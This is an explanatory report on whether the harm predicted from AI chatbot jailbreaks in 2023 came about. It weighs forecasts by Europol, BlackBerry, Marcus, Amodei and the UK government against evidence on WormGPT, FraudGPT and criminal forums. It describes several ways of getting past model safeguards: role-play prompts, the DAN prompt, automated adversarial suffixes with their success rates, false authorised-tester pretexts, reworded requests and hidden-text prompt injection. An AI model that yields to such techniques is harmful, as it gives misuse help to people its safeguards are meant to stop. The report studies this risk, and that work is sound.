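# Did the harm predicted from AI jailbreaks in 2023 arrive?

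## What a jailbreak is and when harm can be put down to one

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives an AI model to get help that the model's safeguards are meant to block. The name comes from unlocking an iPhone to add one's own apps. The term reached the general public in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Security practitioners, police bodies and journalists were soon warning that people would jailbreak chatbots and cause crime and violence on a large scale. Nearly four years later, those warnings can be compared with incident databases, security firms' reports and AI companies' own accounts of misuse. These sources show little harm from 2023 and 2024, then a steep rise in reported AI-assisted break-ins in 2025 and 2026. How much of that rise is due to jailbreaks depends on what counts as a jailbreak and what counts as proof that it made a difference.

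### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained to continue text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns this from text gathered across the internet, including harmful text. Developers then train it further to behave like an assistant. In the process described by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), people first write good answers for the model to imitate. People then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly.

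Refusing is one of the habits a model learns from this training. The training does not erase what the model learned earlier, so a model that declines to explain something can often still explain it. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) point out in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that the training also has conflicting aims, since it rewards both satisfying the user and withholding dangerous answers.

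Companies therefore add filters. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes "classifiers", separate models that read a conversation as it happens and look for particular kinds of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, such as one for spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the answer, or stop the answer. Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and the operator has to choose which mistake to tolerate. For Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic chose to block many harmless security questions so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these blocked but probably innocent requests a "safety margin".

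Anthropic also monitors and acts on accounts. It summarizes a customer's interactions, which can reveal a pattern that no single message would show, and it warns users, closes accounts and tries to stop fraudulent sign-ups. Much of this happens after the model has answered, so it can end a campaign early but will often come too late to stop the first few replies.

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described a jailbreak in April 2023 that got ChatGPT to explain how to pick a lock. Asked directly, ChatGPT declined because lock-picking was illegal. When the user first asked it to play an evil confidant, it described the tools and the steps. The model and the information were the same both times, and the role-play only made a refusal less likely. The trick worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released with tighter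 restrictions. OpenAI told Metz that it warned or suspended people who kept pressing for forbidden material, and sometimes banned them. The case also shows how little a jailbreak can add, since any hobbyist's manual on locks contains the same instructions.

### Terms that sit close to it

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, tried a harmless version in 2023. He added white text to his web page, invisible to a casual visitor, that listed Roko's Basilisk, the villainous AI in a well-known thought experiment, as one of his friends. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the claim. NIST explains that such tricks work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel.

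Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. His definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires that untrusted text be joined to a developer's trusted instructions. For questions of harm, the important difference is that the user gets round the rules in a jailbreak but is usually the victim in a hidden-text injection.

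An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and carry out a task over many steps. The result of each command goes back to the model before it produces the next. A jailbroken agent can therefore take some of the actions that a person would have to take themselves if a jailbroken chatbot had only produced text.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training. People who run their own copy aren't subject to the provider's filters or account bans, and they can retrain the copy until it stops refusing requests.

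Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with a model than with the other means available. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that puts uplift first, under the name "capability gain". If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops. Otherwise, the scale also rates how many kinds of task the technique works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get it.

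The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have scored high for finding it before anyone else knew of it, but scores zero for finding it today because every scanner on the market detects it. Since the same output can score differently at different times, any statement about uplift needs to specify the date it applies to.

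### A flaw, its use and the damage

A working jailbreak is a vulnerability, a gap in the safeguards. Exploitation begins when somebody uses the gap for a harmful purpose. A victim is harmed only if that purpose succeeds, and many attempts fail, so a working jailbreak doesn't by itself show that anyone was harmed. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how language models create threats such as phishing and malware, how developers add measures to prevent them, and how jailbreaks re-enable the threats those measures had held back.

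The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI going wrong, records vulnerabilities separately from harms. Its editors turned down a story about researchers who fooled image-recognition software by altering street signs, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. They file such cases as "issues."

Much of the published research on jailbreaks measures only the vulnerability, so its figures can't show how many people were harmed. Creo and colleagues counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks in 2,224,629 conversations, about 1.6%. But they defined a jailbreak by its output, "regardless of user intent", and their software counted a success whenever it scored both the user's side and the chatbot's side as toxic. It could therefore count an exchange of insults and miss a polite request for help with a fraud. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that laboratory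 success rates are also unreliable, because researchers judge success by such inconsistent criteria.

Incident collections come closer, but most have deliberately loose criteria because they exist to catch trouble early. The AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide* allows entries for alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system is "implicated", and the editors do not adjudicate every claim. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a separate category for hazards, events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident and notes that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025. These criteria are reasonable for prevention, but judging whether predicted harm arrived requires stricter ones.

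### The three-part test

Jailbreak-enabled harm, as the term is used from here on, has to meet three conditions:

1. Damage: someone suffered documented damage.
2. Bypass: someone got past a model's safeguards.
3. Difference: without the bypass, the damage would have been smaller, later or absent.

Damage is usually the easiest to establish, because victims, police and courts leave records. The bypass is harder, since often only the provider and the offender saw the conversation, and the provider has a reputation to protect. The difference the jailbreak made is harder still, because it depends on what would have happened without it. We can only estimate that by asking what the same person could have got that day from a search engine, a ready-made hacking tool or another model. Harm that would otherwise have happened later still counts, so the condition is met if hackers who could have broken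 in unaided after a month's work did it in a day with a jailbroken model.

A case is unproven if there isn't enough evidence to put the harm down to a jailbreak. This is a weaker conclusion than finding evidence that the jailbreak made no difference.

### Four hard cases

Harm that follows from a plain request can't be put down to a jailbreak. If a fraudster asks for a courteous letter from a bank, the model writes it, and a pensioner loses money, the model contributed to the harm, but nobody bypassed a safeguard. The same applies when the model should have refused a request but didn't, because the safeguard failed without anyone trying to defeat it.

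It is harder to say what counts as a jailbreak when the model first refuses a request. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the technique let Fable write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates how a flaw can be exploited (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

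Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the researchers' paper, described their work in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable to review some faulty code for security problems, and it refused. When they asked it to fix the code, it did. They then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several steps by hand. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak inside the safety margin, and Kahn (2026) also used the word "jailbreak" when reporting Moussouris's views in Fortune.

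NIST defines a jailbreak by intent, as a prompt "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Rewording a refused request to get the refused help is therefore a bypass, however ordinary the new wording. The Amazon finding probably meets this bypass condition, but it meets neither of the other two. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had not received a disclosure of any concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It later tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, on the one exploit demonstration, and all eight could produce it. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that result, but running the same task on other available models is about the best evidence anyone can collect on whether a jailbreak made a difference.

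A false reason for a request is a jailbreak if it gets a model to give help it would otherwise refuse, even without strange phrasing or role-play. For example, a user might falsely claim to be a security tester working with the owner's permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows authorised testing, and the company concedes in its list of high-risk uses that the legitimate case and the harmful one can differ only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model cannot verify that from the conversation. The best evidence that the lie mattered is a record of the model refusing the same request without the false claim. If the model would have answered anyway, the case is an ordinary request.

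A criminal who runs an open-weight model with its safeguards removed on a private machine doesn't need to jailbreak it, because it no longer refuses requests. Mozes and colleagues mention WormGPT and FraudGPT, two tools for criminals that sellers built on existing language models and distributed online in 2023. NIST lists jailbreaking and "fine-tuning circumvention", its name for retraining a model until it stops refusing, as separate techniques that serve the same goal, "misuse enablement". If the model never had safeguards, there was nothing to bypass.

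Using a stolen account is not in itself a jailbreak, because the model still refuses whatever it would refuse the account's owner. The owner may get a large bill, but that harm comes from the theft. Anthropic's policy lists jailbreaking, dodging a ban through another account, using stolen payment methods and reselling access without permission as separate offences. The case is different if the provider had already banned the thief, because the ban is a safeguard and the stolen login gets around it. A thief who also persuades the model to do something it would normally refuse has jailbroken it.

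### Two readings, two totals

Which of these cases count as jailbreaks depends on how broadly the word is defined. Narrowly defined, a jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get past safeguards that are still in place on a model. The word can also be used more broadly for any deliberate way around a provider's safeguards, including removing them from a model's weights, evading a ban, and hidden instructions planted by a third party.

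| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, answered at once | No | No |
| False reason that unlocks the help | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model with its safeguards stripped out | No | Yes |
| Stolen account used to get round a ban | No | Yes |

Suppose each row were one incident with a documented victim, and nobody disputed that each bypass made a difference. The accurate total would then be one on the narrow count, three on the broad count, and four in a newspaper's count of crimes committed with AI.

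The narrow total best matches the fear of 2023, that people would talk chatbots out of their rules. But if safeguards on commercial models improve and criminals move to open-weight models with the safeguards removed, the narrow total falls even though victims are no better off. The broad total captures that shift, but it also includes crimes that involved no clever prompt. This report therefore gives both totals from here on. Where a source establishes that someone got past the safeguards but not how, the case counts only toward the broad total.

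## What practitioners and the press predicted in 2023

Many of the alarming statements of 2023 can't be checked as forecasts because they included neither an event nor a date. A forecast that hackers would break into a company with ChatGPT's help by the following January would have both. By contrast, getting a chatbot to explain something its maker wanted it to refuse shows that this can be done, and anyone can check that by repeating it.

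### What people showed could be done

In the months after ChatGPT's release, Europol, the European Union's police agency, held workshops where its specialists in organised crime, cybercrime and terrorism explored how criminals could abuse the chatbot. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on March 27, describes the results. The specialists got GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version, to help with fraud, propaganda, basic malware and other crimes. They then tried the same uses with the newer GPT-4, which OpenAI had described as less likely to answer forbidden requests. All of them still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced than GPT-3.5's.

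Europol wrote that users could get around many of the safeguards "fairly easily". It also reported that OpenAI had blocked the best-known jailbreak at the time, a prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), and that no working version was available when the report was written.

Europol acknowledged that all of the information ChatGPT provided was "freely available on the internet", but it saw a gain in speed. A would-be offender who knew nothing about a type of crime could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps, and a fraudster with basic English could impersonate a company convincingly. Europol did not quantify this uplift, and some of these uses don't need a jailbreak.

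Europol expected phishing and disinformation to become more convincing and thought "dark LLMs", chatbots without safeguards, might become "a key criminal business model of the future". It wrote that crime would become "easier than ever" for people with no prior knowledge. It gave no deadline, probability or number of victims. It cited a December 2022 blog post by the security firm Check Point as evidence that malicious actors were already using ChatGPT to create malware, but the post was a demonstration by researchers.

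Press coverage varied in how much of this caution it kept. Reuters' *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023) stayed close to the original and warned of "potential misuse". The Daily Star's *‘Grim’ criminal abuse of ChatGPT is coming* made a forecast in its headline and attributed it to Europol. Europol had shown what ChatGPT could do for a criminal and had worried about what would follow, but it had not announced a crime wave.

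Rachel Metz's Bloomberg article on jailbreak hobbyists, which Fortune ran on April 8, 2023, used the phrase "real-world dangers" in its headline but reported no victims. It focused on Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who collected jailbreaks on a website where visitors voted on how well they worked. Albert had got ChatGPT to give directions for building weapons and for turning all humans into paperclips. He also used jailbreaks to get imitations of Ernest Hemingway.

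The experts in the article made modest predictions, none with a date by which it could be proved wrong. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society saw mostly "playful hacker behavior" and thought that less playful uses were possible. Mark Riedl, the Georgia Tech professor who had planted hidden text for Bing, expected companies to keep closing old jailbreaks while users found new ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that he expected the stakes to rise a lot over time.

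In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a computer could generate jailbreaks, which people had mostly had to write by hand. They developed the attacks on freely downloadable models, then tried them on the main commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 388 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

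| Model | Plain request | Best single attack | At least one of several attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The PaLM 2 figures are somewhat high because the researchers drew eight answers to each request and counted a success if any answer complied. Early press reports gave slightly higher figures for OpenAI's models, at 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

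GPT-4 resisted the attacks more often than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 almost always resisted them. Zou and colleagues warned against reading too much into these differences. They had developed the attacks on a model trained on ChatGPT's answers, so the attacks may have worked best on OpenAI's models for that reason. They also got Claude 2 to comply in some cases by adding a manual step.

On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues wrote that the extra harm from publishing their jailbreaks was "relatively small for the time being", because handwritten ones were already circulating widely. They expected the risks to grow as people adopted language models more widely and let them act on their own. They were unsure whether companies could ever fully fix the weakness, since researchers had worked on a similar problem in image recognition for ten years without solving it.

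Others reacted more strongly. In the New York Times, Cade Metz (2023) wrote that anyone could now use "any of the leading chatbots" to produce "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the 2.1% success rate against Claude 2. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its safeguards. Aviv Ovadya, who had helped test GPT-4 before its release, said it showed how brittle the defences were. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, saw "no obvious solution". The companies promised to keep improving, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic conceded that there was "more work to be done".

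The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against such attacks. His title calls a jailbreak "prompt injection", a usage Willison complained about. His prediction is firm, but it covers only the vulnerability and not the harm that might result.

### What people said would happen, and when

The prediction with the shortest deadline for a cyberattack came from a survey. In January 2023, the polling company OnePoll surveyed 1,500 IT decision-makers in North America, the UK and Australia for BlackBerry, the former phone maker that now sells security software. According to BlackBerry's *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023), published on February 2, 51% of respondents predicted that "a successful cyberattack being credited to ChatGPT" was less than a year away. Among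 the 500 UK respondents, the share was 48%, the trade site Information Security Buzz reported.

BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023) added that 78% expected such an attack within two years. The deadlines therefore fell in January 2024 and January 2025.

The 51% is the share of respondents who predicted the attack within twelve months, not the probability that it would happen. It doesn't measure how sure each respondent was, and it shows only that the typical one expected the attack within about twelve months. Shishir Singh, the technology chief of BlackBerry's security business, began the second piece by asking whether to expect attacks using ChatGPT in the next 12 to 24 months and answered with "a resounding yes", although nearly half of his respondents had not predicted one within the first 12.

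The word "credited" is harder to interpret. BlackBerry did not specify who had to credit the attack to ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether a vendor's blog post would be enough or a court would have to rule. An attack could also be credited to ChatGPT without any jailbreak, if ChatGPT wrote the phishing email in response to an ordinary request. Respondents most often feared this kind of attack, with 53% naming more believable phishing emails. They also named help for inexperienced hackers and the spread of misinformation (49% each), new malware (48%) and more sophisticated attacks (46%).

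BlackBerry had security products to sell, and both pieces also describe the respondents' interest in buying AI-based ones. Singh was more measured in the press release than the headlines were. He complained of "a lot of hype and scaremongering" and expected hackers to get "a much better handle" on ChatGPT during the year.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, predicted that the first chatbot-related death would come in 2023, "perhaps by suicide", as he later summarised it. He wrote the prediction in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, for a list of predictions for 2023 that Wired published that December. Its form is good because it names an event and a year, but "related" is vague. The word can cover anything from a chatbot that talked someone into suicide to one that a troubled person happened to be using.

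Marcus's prediction of a death was loosely worded, as his own comments show. When Belgian reports of a suicide appeared in spring 2023, he wrote that a chatbot was "(arguably) involved". He later wrote in *A few dark words about chatbots and death* that the prediction "came to pass". He also counted his earlier warnings about misinformation and online scams as fulfilled, but those are harder to credit because he had described trends without setting a level they had to reach. The prediction about a death did not depend on anyone getting past a safeguard.

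Marcus warned urgently about crime and falsehood but gave few dates. In an undated interview with the investment firm Lux Capital, he said the world was "about to be inundated" with false text, because a language model could produce endless variations on a lie. He mentioned that a propagandist might want to evade ChatGPT's guardrails, or might use a different model. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written the day after Europol's report, he argued that language models could now do more damage because criminals had heard of them and developers were connecting them to the outside world. This was a sensible reason to expect harm, but he did not make a forecast specific enough to score.

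Anthropic's chief executive gave the most serious of the dated warnings. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on July 25 about Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the study found that models at the time could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would be able to supply "all the missing pieces". That puts the predicted date between July 2025 and July 2026.

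Amodei's warning applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". It concerned what models would be able to do. He said that this change could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for an attack, but he did not predict that one would happen. He called the risk "substantial" without giving a number, so it is hard to say what result would have proved him wrong. Two or three years without an attack would be compatible with his testimony, even if no company had added any safeguards.

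The condition makes Amodei's warning relevant to jailbreaks. If he was right about the capability, a reliable jailbreak of a 2026 model would be far more dangerous than one of a 2023 model. He also told the senators that guardrails at careful companies would not be enough, because bad actors could steal a model or repurpose an open-source one.

Accounts of Amodei's remarks were most likely to leave out his condition about guardrails. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* goes straight from the "missing pieces" to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", without mentioning guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared AI could be used to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years", which was only the near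 end of his range.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October, contains the most carefully worded forecasts. It includes a scale that assigns percentages to terms, so that "unlikely", for example, means 25–35%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%. The forecasts cover a short period, described in one place as the next 18 months, which would end around April 2025.

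They were almost certain that generative AI would let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks they previously couldn't. They thought it highly likely that criminals' use of it would increase the frequency and sophistication of crimes including scams, fraud, impersonation, ransomware and child sexual abuse images. They considered it unlikely that AI would "fully automate computer hacking by 2025", and they expected criminals to have less success creating novel malware.

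They thought AI could help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and attack planning, but they were almost certain that the need for physical supplies would remain an obstacle to using it in sophisticated physical attacks. They also listed prompt injection among the new weaknesses, a few months after the first paper on hijacking assistants through hidden instructions.

The analysts called automated hacking "unlikely", which on their scale meant roughly a one-in-three chance within about two years. Their fraud forecast is hard to check even with a percentage attached, because fraud was rising for many reasons in 2023 and they did not explain how to separate AI's share of the increase from the rest. Some of their most striking statements have no percentage. For instance, the scale does not include "could", the word they used when they wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion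 of online content" by 2026.

### Who doubted it

In March 2023, just after Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, published an essay titled *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They doubted that the leak would lead to a flood of disinformation. Producing false text was already very cheap, they argued, and the hard part was getting it to people and persuading them, so many of the warnings were about the wrong obstacle.

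The argument applies beyond disinformation. Making one step of a crime easier produces more crime only if that step was holding criminals back. Europol had a plausible case that writing held back fraudsters, whose clumsy English gave them away, while Narayanan and Kapoor had a plausible case that propagandists could already write all the lies they wanted. They can both be right, because the obstacle differs from one crime to another. In early 2023, neither side had much evidence of how much difference chatbots made.

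In December 2023, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argued that training a model to refuse helps ordinary users, who might otherwise come across harmful output by accident. The essay argued that this training does much less against a capable adversary, who has other ways to get what the model withholds, such as using an open-weight model with the refusals trained out.

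If they were right, the jailbreaks of 2023 were less alarming than they looked, because the safeguards had never been the main thing preventing determined criminals from committing crimes. By the same argument, AI-assisted crime could still grow a good deal with jailbreaks accounting for little of it. The narrow and broad totals were designed to distinguish that case.

Some doubters argued that a jailbroken chatbot would give an attacker little extra help. Under Schneier's post on the Zou paper, a reader called Steve commented that bomb instructions were already available in the local library or through a web search, and that an error-prone chatbot's instructions would probably produce a dud or injure the person who built it. This objection is fair for widely published material, but it doesn't address Amodei's argument about the steps that people can't look up.

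The people who warned about crime were often sceptical about catastrophe. Marcus told AFP that he was not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed a public statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, although he did not believe that AI would cause human extinction. He thought the risk was serious, "but not something to panic over". BlackBerry's respondents worried about an attack but expected technology and research professionals to gain more from ChatGPT than criminals would.

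The British government also consulted people who were less worried. It listed Narayanan, along with the much more alarmed Yoshua Bengio, on the panel that reviewed its companion paper, *Frontier AI*, though it noted that the text did not represent the reviewers' views.

### The predictions side by side

The table sorts the predictions by kind of harm. An outcome counts as measurable if outsiders could observe it, even if they might disagree about exactly what qualifies. By that fairly lenient standard, only three predictions had both a date and a measurable outcome: BlackBerry's about a credited attack, the British estimate about fully automated hacking, and Marcus's about a chatbot-related death. Amodei's comes close, since laboratories can test what a model knows, but the condition he attached makes it harder to judge.

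None of those three requires a jailbreak, so if one came true, that alone would not show that the fear of jailbreaks was justified.

| Kind of harm | Prediction | Who and when | Date | Stated confidence | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A successful attack credited to ChatGPT | BlackBerry's respondents, January 2023 | January 2024; January 2025 | 51% of respondents; 78% of respondents | Yes |
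| Hacking | AI fully automates computer hacking | UK government, October 2023 | 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Yes |
| Hacking | Less skilled attackers manage attacks once beyond them | UK government, October 2023 | 2025 | Almost certain (95–100%) | Partly |
| Misuse of models that act on their own | Risks grow as these systems spread | Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | None | None | No |
| Fraud | More convincing phishing, on a larger scale | Europol, March 2023 | None | None | No |
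| Fraud and other crime | AI makes scams, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | UK government, October 2023 | 2025 | Highly likely (80–90%) | No |
| Disinformation | A flood of false text | Marcus, to Lux Capital, undated | "About to" | None | No |
| Disinformation | Synthetic media makes up much of what is online | UK government, October 2023 | 2026 | "Could" | No |
| Disinformation | Cheaper text alone won't bring a tidal wave | Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2023 | None | None | No |
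| Death of a user | First chatbot-related death | Marcus, written August 2022 | End of 2023 | None | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Models can supply all the missing steps, if guardrails are lacking | Amodei, July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | "Substantial risk" | Partly |
| Physical attacks | Physical supplies remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks using AI | UK government, October 2023 | 2025 | Almost certain (95–100%) | Partly |

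## What criminals and state hackers did with chatbots in 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, Europol reported that chatbots without safeguards might become a criminal business, and by June one was on sale. Researchers bought and tested such products and read the forums where criminals discussed them. AI companies published accounts of state-backed hackers they had caught using their services. These studies and company accounts are the main evidence on 2023 and 2024, when many people expected a wave of harm.

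### WormGPT and its rivals

WormGPT's maker advertised it on Hack Forums, an English-language site known for its novices, as a way to do "all sorts of illegal stuff". Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, written for the security firm Trend Micro, gives its price as €100 a month, €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private installation. Another security firm, SlashNext, had WormGPT write an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice and called the result "remarkably persuasive". A journalist's site, Krebs on Security (2023), reproduced the email, and two of its readers thought it was an obvious fake.

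The maker of WormGPT, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security that about 200 customers had paid for it. He had built it on GPT-J, an uncensored model that anyone could download, and he conceded that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". The only advantage he claimed was a larger set of training data. By then he had also started adding restrictions on subjects including murder, ransomware and financial crime.

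Sales stopped on August 8, 2023, the day the interview appeared. The maker blamed the publicity and repeated in the closing announcement that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak.

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments, totaling $28,325, to WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses. The last arrived on September 12, five weeks after the announced closure. WormGPT's best-documented victims are people who tried to buy it. Lin and colleagues paid for access and never received it, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

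There is even less evidence that FraudGPT worked. From July 22, 2023, adverts offered it for $90 to $200 a month, depending on the site, and promised undetectable malware, phishing pages and hacking lessons. By August, the Telegram channel that had advertised it had stopped offering it. Sancho and Ciancaglini found promotional material and demonstration videos but no proof that it worked. They suspected that FraudGPT and three products sold alongside it simply added a jailbreak to users' requests and passed them to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. Lin and colleagues also paid for FraudGPT, and again received nothing.

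An analyst at the security firm LevelBlue tried to reproduce WormGPT's advertised results with ordinary ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote the same Python script shown in WormGPT's advert once the request sounded legitimate. It refused to write the phishing email when asked outright, but produced a usable version after the analyst reworded the request, which is a mild jailbreak. LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* concludes that there was not much difference between the products. The analyst had no access to WormGPT and relied on samples its seller had picked, so the comparison probably favors WormGPT.

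### The products that did work

Lin and colleagues also tested existing criminal chatbots. They searched nine underground markets and forums, found 14 commercial services and got hold of nine. They found 198 more chatbots, all free, on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate sites where people can publish their own.

Most of these products depended on somebody else's model. Lin and colleagues recovered 182 different jailbreak prompts that the sellers and hobbyists had used against five public models, most often OpenAI's. Three of the paid services ran on older OpenAI models that answered nearly anything, and stopped working when OpenAI retired those models on January 4, 2024. By March, only four of the nine were still running.

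The researchers asked the nine services for programs that would exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a piece of call-centre software. They got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled, but none of the 22 broke into a real installation. Eight only printed a description of the flaw, and another eight downloaded the web page about it. The services did somewhat better against training software that deliberately contains many security flaws, where seven of 39 programs succeeded.

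Lin and colleagues then showed phishing and genuine emails to 83 adults in the United States. The participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails collected before GPT-3.5 came out. They were generally suspicious, mistaking more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing, and they could not see the sender addresses or links that people normally use to judge an email. Still, the result goes against Europol's expectation that chatbots would make phishing more convincing. The chatbots' emails tended to demand account details urgently, while most of the ordinary ones tried to start a conversation or get the reader to open an attachment.

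Criminal chatbots were certainly in demand. The free ones on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the same site. These figures don't show whether the users were criminals or just curious, or what they did with the answers.

When Trend Micro looked again in 2024, WormGPT was still the only criminal language model it had found, SecurityWeek (2024) reported. But sales of jailbroken access to ordinary models had grown. Other sellers kept using WormGPT's name as a brand after the original product was gone, according to Information Security Buzz.

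### What criminals told one another

In November 2023, the British security firm Sophos published a study of four prominent forums. Exploit and XSS are Russian-language sites whose members are more professional, while Breach Forums and Hack Forums attract more beginners. On two of the four, Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period.

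Members of cybercrime forums shared jailbreaks, but most were already on social media and YouTube. They also sold stolen ChatGPT accounts. Beginners showed off simple AI-written malware, nearly all of it in Python, while more professional members mostly discussed what might be possible later. The administrator of one forum, XSS, set up a GPT-3.5 chatbot for members. It refused to write malware, and a member who tried to jailbreak it failed.

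Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* reports little evidence of anyone admitting to using AI in a real attack, but warns that livelier discussions could have happened in less visible places.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has a much larger collection, with more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) extracted 97,895 discussion threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers read and classified about 3,200 of them. They drew 600 of these at random, half of them spread across topics, and a language model chose the rest because they seemed to be about coding with AI. One of the two researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples were essential because the model's selection alone would have made AI coding look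 far more common than it was.

Hughes and colleagues found plenty of excitement about WormGPT and similar products. People asked for free access, speculated about the future and posted chats in which the bot discussed forbidden subjects in general terms. The researchers saw no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used these tools to learn hacking or build working software. Beginners were better off with ready-made attack scripts, which were already cheap or free. Experienced programmers did save time with ordinary chatbots, mostly on routine code that no safeguard would have blocked.

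Sancho and Ciancaglini, by contrast, concluded in 2023 that ChatGPT had "tremendously lowered" the bar to becoming a cybercriminal, since people could ask for malware in plain English. Forum members who tried this reported that they needed to understand code to see what had broken and ask for the right fix. Their reports are better evidence of how much ChatGPT helps beginners than an inference from what it can produce, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

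AI caught on most in businesses that had been automated for years: junk websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and romance scams. In a post from early 2025, a seller of sexual content described winning people's trust with a deepfaked face, a cloned voice and sometimes a live fake video call. The post mentions no jailbreak. If the account is true, the seller was deceiving paying customers with software bought for the purpose.

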